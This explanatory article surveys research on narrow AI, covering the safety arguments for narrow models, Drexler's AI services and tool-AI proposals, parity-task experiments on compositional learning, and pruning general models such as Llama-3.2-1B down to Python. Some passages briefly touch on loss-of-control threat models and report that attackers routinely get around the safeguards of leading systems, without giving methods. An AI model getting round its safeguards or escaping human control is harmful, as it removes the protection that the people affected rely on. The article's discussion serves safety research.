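# Making narrow AI: why some skills need broad training, and why they are hard to separate

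## What narrow AI is, and why some want it for safety

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs well in one field and poorly, or not at all, outside it. A pocket calculator is an extreme example, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a more impressive one. By contrast, developers train general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a large part of the public internet, and the same model can debug a program, summarise a contract and suggest a recipe. Most of the money in AI goes into general models. A much smaller line of research is about whether a model can learn one of these skills without the others, and many of the people interested in this are worried about safety.

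A narrow model is competent in one field and lacks most skills outside it, where a skill is the ability to do one kind of task. A general model has learned from broad data and is competent in many fields. Narrowness comes in degrees, and where a field ends is partly a choice. A chess program needs only chess skills, but a model that writes Python also has to read comments in English, do some arithmetic and often know a little about the program's subject, such as tax or genetics.

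Narrowness is also different from small size, though people often confuse the two. Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion adjustable numbers, is tiny by current standards but still general, because it does many things, though few of them very well. A translation system could be a hundred times larger and only translate. We might expect a model with fewer skills to need fewer parts, and many researchers hope it will, but shrinking a model does not prove that it has lost any particular skill.

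### Networks, skills and three ways to make a narrow model

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative values into zero. A computer sets the weights during training. It runs the network on examples, calculates a loss (a number that rises as the outputs get worse) and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and its loss on each piece is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

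The training distribution is the mix of material from which the examples come, for instance the Python files on a code-sharing site, or the whole web. Narrowness can be measured by comparing a model's average loss on different distributions. A narrow model has a low loss on the distribution of its own field and a high loss on most others. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is still open". A feature is usually a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron usually takes part in many features, so it is hard to remove a model's French by finding and deleting particular neurons.

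In *On the creation of narrow AI*, an MIT paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark asked when one can train a strong narrow model using only data from its field, and how one can move particular skills from a large general model into a small specialised one. Companies that want a model for theorem proving or computer security usually avoid both questions by taking a general model and training it a bit more on that subject. This adds skill in the field without any attempt to remove the model's other skills.

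The paper compares three ways to make a narrow model. Training from scratch starts with random weights and shows the network only examples from the target field. Distillation also starts with a fresh small network, but trains it to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model. These outputs carry more information than the correct answers alone because they include the probabilities the teacher gave to wrong answers. Pruning starts with the general model and removes the parts, such as neurons, that seem to matter least for the field, usually with some further training to repair the damage. Pruning did best in the paper's tests on handwritten digits and Python code. The tests measured only the models' size and their performance within the field, not what else they could still do, so they do not show how narrow the models are.

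### The safety case

Michaud and colleagues want narrow models partly for efficiency, since a coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge that programmers will never use. They also want them for safety, and suggest several ways that narrow models might be safer. These suggestions draw on other people's work, and the paper's experiments do not test them.

A narrow model might be safer because it would have fewer dangerous capabilities. Developers train general models to refuse requests for help with, say, chemical weapons, but these safeguards can fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that human experts and automated attacks can consistently get around the safeguards of leading systems. It cites one competition that produced over 60,000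 exploits against 19 commercial products. A model that never learned the relevant chemistry could not provide that help even if someone got around its safeguards. This holds only if the skill is truly absent, which is hard to establish.

Narrow models may also be easier to understand and to check. A general system is hard to check partly because nobody can list in advance everything it should not do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Its example is an agent that only resolves calendar conflicts, for which people can at least write precise safety requirements. But only the agent's task and the three pieces of software it may call are narrow, and the underlying language model can be fully general.

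*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends that public agencies prefer a narrow tool wherever a viable one exists. It argues that narrow tools have bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs and decades of testing practice behind them. A similar caution applies here, because this argument credits the tools' safety largely to how people build them. A model made by narrowing a general one has a narrow task, but its weights come from training on a large part of the web, so it would not automatically have the same safety benefit. Bengio and colleagues say that current methods for providing mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour are not practical for frontier systems. One of the approaches they list is assembling systems from smaller verified components.

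The most ambitious hope is that narrow AI would reduce the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues some course and people can no longer stop it. Michaud and colleagues reason that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so an ecosystem of limited tools should carry less of this risk. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality, and intelligence within a domain. AlphaFold has only intelligence in its domain, and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but they still rate its loss-of-control risk as negligible because it could only drive.

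### Services and tools

An older version of the idea comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed thinking about AI as services that each perform a task with a bounded purpose, such as translating a document. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single agent that improves itself until it outclasses everyone. Drexler argued that AI research is itself a set of tasks, so people can automate it one task at a time. At the limit, there would be services for every task, including developing new services, and together they would provide general intelligence without a general agent. He called this Comprehensive AI Services.

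He thinks it would be safer mainly because it keeps developing AI separate from using it. A translation program doesn't need machinery for building better AI, and people can thoroughly test a stable, single-purpose product before releasing it. They can also have independent systems check one another's work.

Drexler wanted to limit an AI service's task but allowed it broad knowledge. His favourite example is a translation system with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. All of this knowledge would make it a better translator, and he thought none of it would make the system do anything except translate. He even expected the best division of expertise inside such a system to be "soft", with the part that handles chemistry textbooks drawing on the part that handles mathematics. So a Drexler service need not be a narrow model. If he is right, limiting the task provides much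 of the protection against loss of control, and the remaining reasons to limit the knowledge are to prevent misuse and to make the system easier to inspect.

Tegmark has argued publicly for what he calls "tool AI". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". AGI is AI that can do virtually any task as well as people can. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of his 2025 talk in Lisbon, he defined controllable tools as systems with one or two of the three properties above.

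Anthony Aguirre, his colleague at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, is more guarded. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, warns that systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. Aguirre considers tools neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. For any system that acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He still argued for tools in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026). But he also counts some systems that are not narrow as tools, such as general ones that stay at human level. Narrow models are thus one kind of tool AI, and the case for tool AI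 could hold without them.

### Objections

Michaud and colleagues open by observing that the best systems at mathematics and coding are general models that can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Their work on an artificial task suggests that one reason is that some hard skills are much easier to learn when the training data also cover simpler ones, though they stress that the task is contrived.

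Defenders of tool AI reply with counterexamples. Keep The Future Human points to systems for speech, images, games and scientific prediction that are much narrower than chatbots and superhuman at what they do. Bengio and colleagues add that people often ask AI simple questions that don't need the strongest model. These replies seem right for fields with plenty of their own data and a clear measure of success. They are less convincing for mathematics and programming, where general models lead. Aguirre accepts that forgoing AGI has drawbacks, including slower progress in medicine, but argues that they are worth accepting because humanity can always build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely.

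Even if strong narrow models were available, people might not want them. A general model needs no custom development, and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* concedes that agencies will often have no viable narrow alternative, because the data do not exist or the cost is too high. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, found usage shifting towards general-purpose tools that let agents act in open environments such as the internet. The study covered tools, not models, so it is indirect evidence that people may prefer general models.

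Drexler argued that the incentives to build AGI agents were surprisingly weak, because customers, armies and companies want things done, and services can do them. He meant agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals, which most buyers of AI agents don't want. Still, the trend has gone against his broader picture. AI companies are automating their own research task by task, much as he expected, but they are doing it with general models.

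Tegmark and Aguirre want governments to rule out the dangerous combination rather than leave it to the market. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Tegmark called for safety standards that AI companies must meet before release, as restaurants and drug makers do, and for a ban on AI that improves itself. Companies also have some commercial reason to move in this direction, since Bengio and colleagues name worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of agents. It is unclear whether this favours narrow models or just general models with stronger safeguards.

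A narrow model can still be dangerous in its own field, and a model that knows only virology is among those some people would least want released to the public. Drexler listed help for bad actors among the risks of the AI services he described. Aguirre would put strong restrictions on what developers may release. At present, someone who wants a new chemical weapon has to find and persuade a team of chemists, and a capable, obedient AI would remove that obstacle. Narrowness makes access easier to control to the extent that a tool with one function has obvious risks, so a regulator can decide who should have it. But Bengio and colleagues note that some laboratory protocols serve both benign and harmful experiments, so a model that is useful to vaccine researchers will hold some dangerous knowledge unless someone manages to remove that part.

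One worry is that people will join narrow tools together until the whole is general. Drexler intended this, and wrote that the "C" in his acronym is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. The advantage he expected was a system with clearly separated components that people can test individually. Keep The Future Human likewise proposes composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI and humans can monitor how the components work together.

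Both replies make safety depend on how the parts are combined. Bengio and colleagues point out that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. They also observe that some harmful tasks break down into steps that each look harmless. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he left the question of how to stop a group of services from behaving like an agent to further study.

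### Many circuits or one algorithm

All of this matters only if strong narrow models are possible in the fields where people would want them. That depends on what makes general models general, a question Michaud and colleagues raise at the end of their paper. One possibility is that a general model has accumulated an enormous collection of circuits, each good for its own kind of task. A circuit is a group of features, and the connections between them, that together carry out some computation. In that case, it should be possible in principle to move the circuits for organic chemistry into a small network without losing anything chemistry needs. Another possibility is that the intelligence of these models is better described as a single algorithm that they apply to everything. Then there would be no chemistry part to move, and a narrow model as strong as a general one would presumably have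 to contain the whole algorithm.

A circuit can be spread across thousands of neurons and still be distinct, so the way features spread across neurons does not settle whether skills can be separated. Extracting such a circuit would be an engineering problem, though possibly a hard one. A model might also store its knowledge of each field in separable circuits but use shared circuits to reason about every field. Narrowing such a model could remove its knowledge of virology but leave its ability to relearn virology from a textbook.

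## Training on narrow data alone: when it works and when it fails

Training from scratch on narrow data is the most direct way to make a narrow model, and chess programs show that it can work. It may fail if the desired skill depends on simpler skills that examples from the field don't teach. In real fields, nobody knows exactly which skills depend on which, so Michaud and colleagues studied the question with an artificial puzzle where they could set these dependencies.

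### A puzzle made of parities

The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. In the sparse parity task, each string is labeled with the parity of only a few of its bits, and the learner has to work out which ones from examples. It might see strings of 64 random bits, each labeled with the parity of bits 3, 17, 40 and 58.

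Someone who has found three of the four bits still can't predict the label better than a coin toss, because the fourth bit is random and flips the answer half the time. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, explains that the parities of any two different sets of bits are uncorrelated, even if the sets differ by a single bit. Training relies on small changes that lower the loss, and in this task those are very hard to find. The examples contain all the necessary information, so the obstacle is the training method. The essay points out that each example amounts to a linear equation about which bits count, so an undergraduate who knows some algebra could solve the 64-bit puzzle from about 128 of them.

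Networks can still learn small parities. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn them, after a long stretch with no visible improvement and then a sudden drop in the loss. On small puzzles, the number of training steps needed was roughly the length of the string raised to a power that grows with the number of bits that determine the answer. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training gradually strengthens the right bits throughout, rather than finding them by chance, although this progress doesn't show in the loss or the accuracy.

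*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), an earlier paper by Michaud, Tegmark and two colleagues, put many sparse parities into one dataset. "Control bits" at the front of each string determine which parity applies to it. Networks learned these subtasks at different times, with the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. But the subtasks were independent of one another, unlike most of what people learn.

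The newer task, compositional multitask sparse parity (CMSP), adds that dependence. Each control bit has its own set of task bits, and the sets don't overlap. A sample with only one control bit on is atomic, and its label is the parity of that control bit's task bits. A sample with several control bits on is composite, and its label is the parity of all their task bits combined.

Suppose there are three control bits and nine task bits. The first control bit goes with task bits 2, 5 and 9, the second with 1, 4 and 6, and the third with 3, 7 and 8. If the task bits are 101110010 and the control bits are 100, only the first subtask is on. Task bits 2, 5 and 9 are 0, 1 and 0, which contain a single one, so the label is 1. If the control bits are 110, the second subtask is also on. Task bits 1, 4 and 6 are 1, 1 and 0, so the six bits together contain three ones, and the label is again 1.

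A quicker way to get the composite answer is to combine the parities of the two sets. The first set has parity 1 and the second has parity 0, and the parity of 1 and 0 is 1. A network that has already learned the two atomic subtasks can combine their answers without processing all six bits at once. But its training data consists only of twelve-bit strings and their labels, so it has to discover both the sets and the shortcut.

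### With and without the simpler subtasks

The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits for each subtask. The composite subtask with all four control bits on is therefore a parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with different random starting weights, on equal numbers of samples from each of five subtasks (four atomic and one composite). Each network had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 128 neurons each. Within two billion samples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite subtask, typically after no more than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on composite samples alone learned it within two billion.

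Only a fifth of the mixed data was composite, so each network trained on the mixture got at most 400 million composite samples, while each network that failed on composite data alone got two billion. The easier samples in the rest of the mixture helped far more than the composite samples they replaced. Still, 13 of the 40 networks trained on the mixture failed.

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on the mixture:

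| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Adjustable numbers | Networks that learned the composite subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| 1 | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

The extra layer seems to help, and size doesn't explain why, since the wide single-layer networks had as many adjustable numbers as the two-layer ones. With 40 runs each, some of the difference between 27 and 19 could be luck. The difference in speed is clearer, with the two-layer networks learning much faster.

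This may be because the four-bit atomic subtasks are easier to learn than the full 16-bit task. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that learns the subtasks can compute the four partial parities in its first layer, so its second layer only needs to compute the parity of those four values. The counts are a guide to relative difficulty, not to the number of training steps, because Barak and colleagues' result means that networks don't try the sets one by one.

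The explanation can't be complete, because Michaud and colleagues observed that networks with a single hidden layer also learn faster from the mixture than from composite samples alone, and these networks have no later layer in which to combine partial parities. Perhaps the atomic samples help by revealing which 16 of the 64 bits matter. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a construction in which one hidden layer computes a parity exactly by counting the ones among the relevant bits. It needs one more neuron than there are relevant bits, so 17 would be enough here. A network that had already learned which bits are relevant would be partway to that solution. If this guess is right, simpler data can help a network learn which inputs matter, as well as giving it parts to reuse.

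Earlier theory had shown that every method of a certain broad type must fail on some large parity. Shoshani and Shamir proved that every large parity is hard for a network with one hidden layer under a noisy form of gradient training, and that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits that count. Michaud and colleagues cite this theorem to help explain their 16-bit result. But for a run of a million steps, which is how long the failed networks trained, the theorem guarantees nothing about parities of fewer than about 250 bits, so the evidence at 16 bits comes from the experiment itself.

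### How broad do the data have to be?

Michaud and colleagues conclude that learning a narrow skill sometimes requires broad training. This conclusion applies to ordinary training methods using up to two billion samples. A longer run on narrow data alone might succeed, and the algebraic method would need very few examples.

The "broad" data that helped in this experiment consisted of the composite skill's own components, much as a mathematics course teaches multiplication tables before long multiplication. The experiment doesn't show whether data on unrelated subjects, such as Roman history, would have helped.

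Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, came closer to testing this. They trained a small network on two 2-bit parities together with a 4-bit parity over the same four bits. The network began to learn the 4-bit parity right after it had learned the two smaller ones. When they replaced the 4-bit parity with one over four different bits, the network learned it much later. The two smaller parities were the same in both cases, but they helped far more when they were components of the larger one.

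The same paper offers a simple equation for how skills compete during training:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

Here u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, p_i is how often the skill comes up, η is the overall speed of learning, and N₀ stands for wasted effort. Each skill gets a share of the network's progress, and every other unlearned skill reduces that share by making the denominator larger. For a skill with components, the model multiplies its rate by a factor that is zero as long as any component is completely unlearned. In this model, learning a skill's components is worth the slowdown, while learning unrelated subjects only slows the skill down. But the model assumes that skills are independent unless someone specifies a link, so it couldn't reveal an unexpected benefit from an unrelated subject.

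Other theory suggests that the effect is not limited to parities. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn chains of look-ups. In its informal example, the model reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To answer what day John plays, it must already know that a quarterback plays football. For methods that learn only from averages over many examples, a standard mathematical stand-in for gradient training, the amount of training needed to learn long chains from long chains alone grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the data also include chains of one, two, four, eight and so on links, the amount needed grows only polynomially. This holds whether the short chains come first or are mixed in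 from the beginning.

The short chains are the same task with fewer steps, so most people would still call such a training set narrow. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which the easy examples are ones whose irrelevant parts vary little, and these also stay within the field. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that for hard parity problems, a single mixture of examples with answers of different lengths can replace a staged curriculum. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a program can learn some functions from a different distribution of examples but not from the one it will be tested on, so the common assumption that training data should match the eventual task as closely as possible is sometimes wrong.

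All of this favours a narrow model that trains on its field plus a chosen set of prerequisites, but someone has to know what those prerequisites are, or the learner has to find them. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that creates its own curriculum by splitting a long calculation into shorter ones, learning those and joining the results. For a calculation of T steps, the number of correct intermediate answers needed grows in proportion to T with the standard approach, but more slowly than any fixed power of T with this one. The learner must be able to request the correct answer at any step, and the current state must contain everything from earlier steps that later steps need, as a running total does. In games, self-play can provide a similar curriculum without anyone designing it. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess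 and other board games, learned by playing against itself, so its opponents improved as it did.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer, and developers use these checks to train language models by trial and error. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) examines a simplified version in which the model already has every component skill and only has to learn the right sequence. The model learns efficiently if choosing the right step makes a correct final answer more likely. Otherwise it can take exponential time or settle on a wrong sequence, and a poor starting model can fail to learn even very simple combinations. So even with checkable answers, a narrow model would probably still have to acquire the component skills some other way before this kind of training could help it much.

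### Real skills

Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects are as strong on real tasks. There are at least two reasons to expect them to be weaker.

In a CMSP task built from four partial parities, knowing three of them helps no more than knowing none. Partial knowledge is more useful for most real skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) combines parities by a different rule: the label is 0 only if a simpler subtask's answer and one further parity are both 1. A network that knows only the further parity can determine the label whenever that parity is 0, which is half the time. In one of the paper's runs, the loss on a composite task fell in two stages, as expected.

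Minniti and colleagues also varied the mix of data. Networks learned the simple tasks first when composite samples were only slightly more common than simple ones, but mostly learned the composite tasks first, by a more direct route, when composite samples were five times as common. The researchers' explanation is that the time needed to learn a task is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the task comes up. If they are right, whether a skill depends on simpler ones is partly determined by the training data. The experiments used parities and number naming, so they don't show how far this holds for language in general.

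The second reason is that Michaud and colleagues' composite-only data contained no easy cases, whereas real data from a single field usually contain some. A collection of Python files includes three-line functions as well as compilers, and recordings of driving include plenty of empty roads. An ordinary narrow dataset may therefore be more like the mixture that worked than the composite-only data that failed. Michaud and colleagues say that in many fields one can train a specialised model on that field's data alone, and they give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need training on a broad collection of text. AlphaFold, which learned from protein sequences and structures, is another example.

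Even when a network sees the components of a task, it can learn the whole task without building on them, though it may then be less reliable. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on an arithmetic task that chains two exponentials. One group of models saw examples of each single exponential and then of the combination, all within the same sequence, while the other group saw single and combined exponentials only in separate sequences. Both groups reached high accuracy, but a simple test could recover the intermediate results only from the first group's internal representations. The first group also made fewer errors on new combinations.

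For full-scale language models the evidence is indirect. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion adjustable numbers through their training. They tested them on 91 small tasks, of which 38 were chains of simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. Models usually became able to do the chains after they could do the separate steps. The order in which tasks appeared was also similar across models, although one of them had trained on data oriented towards code and another on data oriented towards ordinary language. (The similarity disappeared when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy.)

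We would expect this if skills build on one another, but it is weak evidence that broad data are necessary. A chain is harder than its separate steps, so a model would probably learn it later anyway. All nine models also had broad training data, so there was no narrow model for comparison.

A more direct test for programming would be to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, one on code alone and one on code and general text, and compare them on difficult programs. None of these studies did that. The strength of general models at programming can't settle whether programming needs broad training, because companies would have reason to build general models even if it didn't, since one model can serve many kinds of customer.

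Difficult programming requires some English and arithmetic, and probably the ability to follow an argument. A collection of code doesn't teach all of these skills, though they are much less than what the whole web teaches. The list of skills needed for mathematics or medicine could be far longer, and no one has written it. A developer without such a list can still train a model on everything and then try to remove the skills it doesn't need.

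## Cutting a general model down to one field

A general model has already learned the prerequisites for a field, so the remaining task is to work out which parts of the network are needed for that field and remove the others. Michaud and colleagues score each part by how much the field depends on it, then remove the lowest-scoring parts until the network is as small as they want. They then train the network further on examples from the field, a step called recovery training.

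### Scores, penalties and distillation

For a neuron, the "part" consists of its incoming weights, its outgoing weights and a constant called the bias. The most direct way to score a part g is to switch it off and see how much the loss changes:

s_g = | average of [ L(θ) − L(θ without g) ] |

In this ablation score, L is the loss, θ is all the network's weights, and the average is over examples from the target field. The score ignores whether removing a neuron raises or lowers the loss, so a neuron that makes the model worse at the field also gets a high score and stays. The score also considers each part alone. If two neurons do the same job, the network can lose either one, so both may score low, and pruning both would then do more harm than the scores suggest.

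Ablation scores require a separate test for every part, and Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons in each layer. For large models, Michaud and colleagues use an estimate called the attribution score:

ŝ_g = | Σ_(i in g) (∂L/∂θ_i) × (−θ_i) |

Each term multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to one weight by the change that would bring that weight to zero. A single calculation gives the slopes for all the weights. But the estimate assumes the slope stays the same as the weight moves to zero, which is often wrong for large changes.

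It is also possible to make a network easier to prune by training it further on the field with a group lasso penalty. The training then minimises

L(θ) + λ Σ_g √( Σ_(i in g) θ_i² )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes the pull towards zero as strong on a group of small weights as on a group of large ones. Groups that do little for the field therefore tend to shrink to almost nothing, and removing them costs little. Since the training examples all come from the field, nothing in this loss protects the model's other skills.

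Distillation, the main alternative to pruning, trains a small network (the student) to match the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for each possible answer and q is the student's. A setting called the temperature first evens out both sets of probabilities, which gives the small ones more influence.

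### Why skills are hard to cut apart

Pruning is hard because most neurons take part in many features, rather than some handling only Python and others only chemistry. This may be partly because training does little to favor keeping a feature in one neuron when a pattern across fifty works equally well. Another possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks have more features to represent than they have neurons. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature is a different mixture of the two, although the features interfere somewhat when several are active together.

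A skill is nonlocal if it is not confined to a set of model parts that someone could keep or remove separately. Two skills are entangled if they share parts, so keeping one tends to keep the other.

Michaud and colleagues looked for entanglement in CMSP, the parity puzzle in which composite subtasks build on atomic ones. They trained networks on two families of subtasks that had no task bits in common. Each family had three atomic subtasks of three bits each and a composite subtask that combined all nine bits. Some neurons had high ablation scores for most of the subtasks in both families, even though a network could have used separate neurons for each family.

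The researchers then pruned the networks to keep the first family's composite subtask and remove the second's. Accuracy on the first fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of recovery training could restore it even after fairly heavy pruning. The networks could not have learned the subtask from composite samples alone in so few steps, so some of the mechanism for it must have survived. The second subtask often partly survived too. Even after the researchers had pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the first to 98% accuracy, a little extra training often brought back part of the second. They tried five network widths and several sets of random starting weights, and in some of the networks the second subtask did not come back.

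Group lasso training worked much better. After 10,000 steps of it on the first composite subtask, the network could lose more neurons and still perform that subtask, and attempts to recover the second failed at every sparsity tested. The extra training, rather than the penalty, may explain part of this result, because networks tend to lose skills they are no longer trained on. The recovery attempts were also short, so longer ones might have succeeded. Finally, neither family of subtasks depended on the other, whereas Python and written English have a good deal in common.

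### Handwritten digits and Python

The next test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and the target field was the even digits. The general model had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of the test digits. Michaud and colleagues compared four ways of getting a small network to 97% accuracy on even digits: training from scratch, distillation, pruning with group lasso, and pruning by attribution score followed by recovery training. For a given number of neurons, both kinds of pruning generally needed fewer training examples than training from scratch or distillation. Heavy pruning could also produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that reached 97%, which the other two methods could not do consistently. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Cutting the network down quickly, letting its accuracy collapse and then retraining it often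 worked best.

They narrowed the language model Llama-3.2-1B to predicting Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They removed neurons and, in later runs, dimensions of the residual stream. The residual stream is a list of 2,048 numbers for each piece of text, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Removing one dimension therefore means deleting weights throughout the model.

Without recovery training, the loss rose quickly even at low sparsity. Group lasso training slowed the rise but made the unpruned model slightly worse. A fairly small amount of recovery training repaired the damage with or without group lasso, so the researchers dropped group lasso and just pruned and retrained. They compared the pruned models with networks of various sizes, either trained from scratch on Python or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of Python data, the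 pruned models reached a substantially lower loss. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

This comparison counts only the data used to make the narrow model. It leaves out Llama's original training, which gave the pruned networks a large head start. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the parent model's training too, though for small general models rather than narrow ones. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text), removed half of its weights and retrained it on another 50 billion. They also trained networks with the pruned model's design from scratch, some on 50 billion tokens and some on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

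| Pruning method | What it removes | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Neurons and residual dimensions | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Neurons and attention heads | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

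(Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another.)

Pruning clearly beat training from scratch on 50 billion tokens, but the results were mixed against training from scratch on 250 billion. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps its advantage when it removes individual weights, but that longer training can match it when larger parts are removed. FLAP is an exception in their results, and since they trained each model only once, differences of about a point could be due to chance. Pruning's advantage also shrank as they removed more of the model, and with 81% removed it had almost disappeared, even against the shorter training from scratch.

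Whether the parent's training should count as part of the cost of a narrow model depends on who is making it and why. A company that downloads Llama doesn't pay for its training, and one parent can supply any number of narrow models. But if the aim is a world without strong general models, there may be no parent to prune.

This result is also hard to apply to narrow models, because Xu and colleagues trained their from-scratch networks on the same broad data as the parent. The equivalent for Python would be a network trained on as much Python as the parent had data in total. If programming depends on skills that are hard to learn from Python files, even that network might not match a pruned general model, and more Python data would not close the gap.

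### Random pruning and specialised neurons

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama at random, and after recovery training this worked about as well as pruning by attribution score. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. The model pruned by attribution score was better at first. After 5,365 steps, it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

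This may mean that Llama's skill at Python is so spread out that one half of the network is about as useful as another. Or recovery training may have rebuilt what the random cuts destroyed, which would explain why the scored model led at first and then lost its lead. Recovery training probably didn't rebuild everything, because pruned models generally needed far less Python data than models trained from scratch.

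Inaccurate attribution scores could be a third reason. Michaud and colleagues compared these scores with true ablation scores on one batch of Python files. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so choosing residual dimensions by score was close to choosing them at random. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neuron scores were reasonably accurate and the run removed half of the neurons. There are only 2,048 residual dimensions, so someone could measure their ablation scores directly and repeat the comparison.

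The answer matters for safety because if a random half of the network works as well on Python as a carefully chosen half, the choice of parts does little to make the model narrow. Any narrowing would have to come from retraining on Python alone, or from the general damage of removing so many parts.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, also found signs that skills are spread out. They grouped the modules (blocks of weights) of three Llama-type models by the skills that seemed to rely on them. Training only the group linked to certain skills gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the same number of random modules, and training all the modules worked best. However, the modules where training most easily improves a skill may not be the ones that store it.

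Without retraining, the choice of which parts to remove can matter a great deal. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, tested four ways of scoring neurons from the weights alone, using each to choose 10% of Llama-3.2-1B's neurons to remove. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on Wikipedia text rose by 54% with one score, and its performance collapsed with each of the other three.

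The evidence for specialised parts is stronger in mixture-of-experts models. These contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six such models. They scored each neuron by its contribution to its layer's output, accounting for the weight the router gave its expert. For each of nine kinds of text, including code, medicine and mathematics, they then picked the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

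The neurons picked using two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. So the models do have neurons that specialise in a field, even without being pruned or retrained to be narrow. But 15–24% is still two to four times the overlap expected by chance, and on average only 28–40% of the neurons picked for one kind of text were exclusive to it. This somewhat overstates how entangled the fields are, because some of the nine kinds were the same subject in two formats, such as multiple-choice questions and longer answers.

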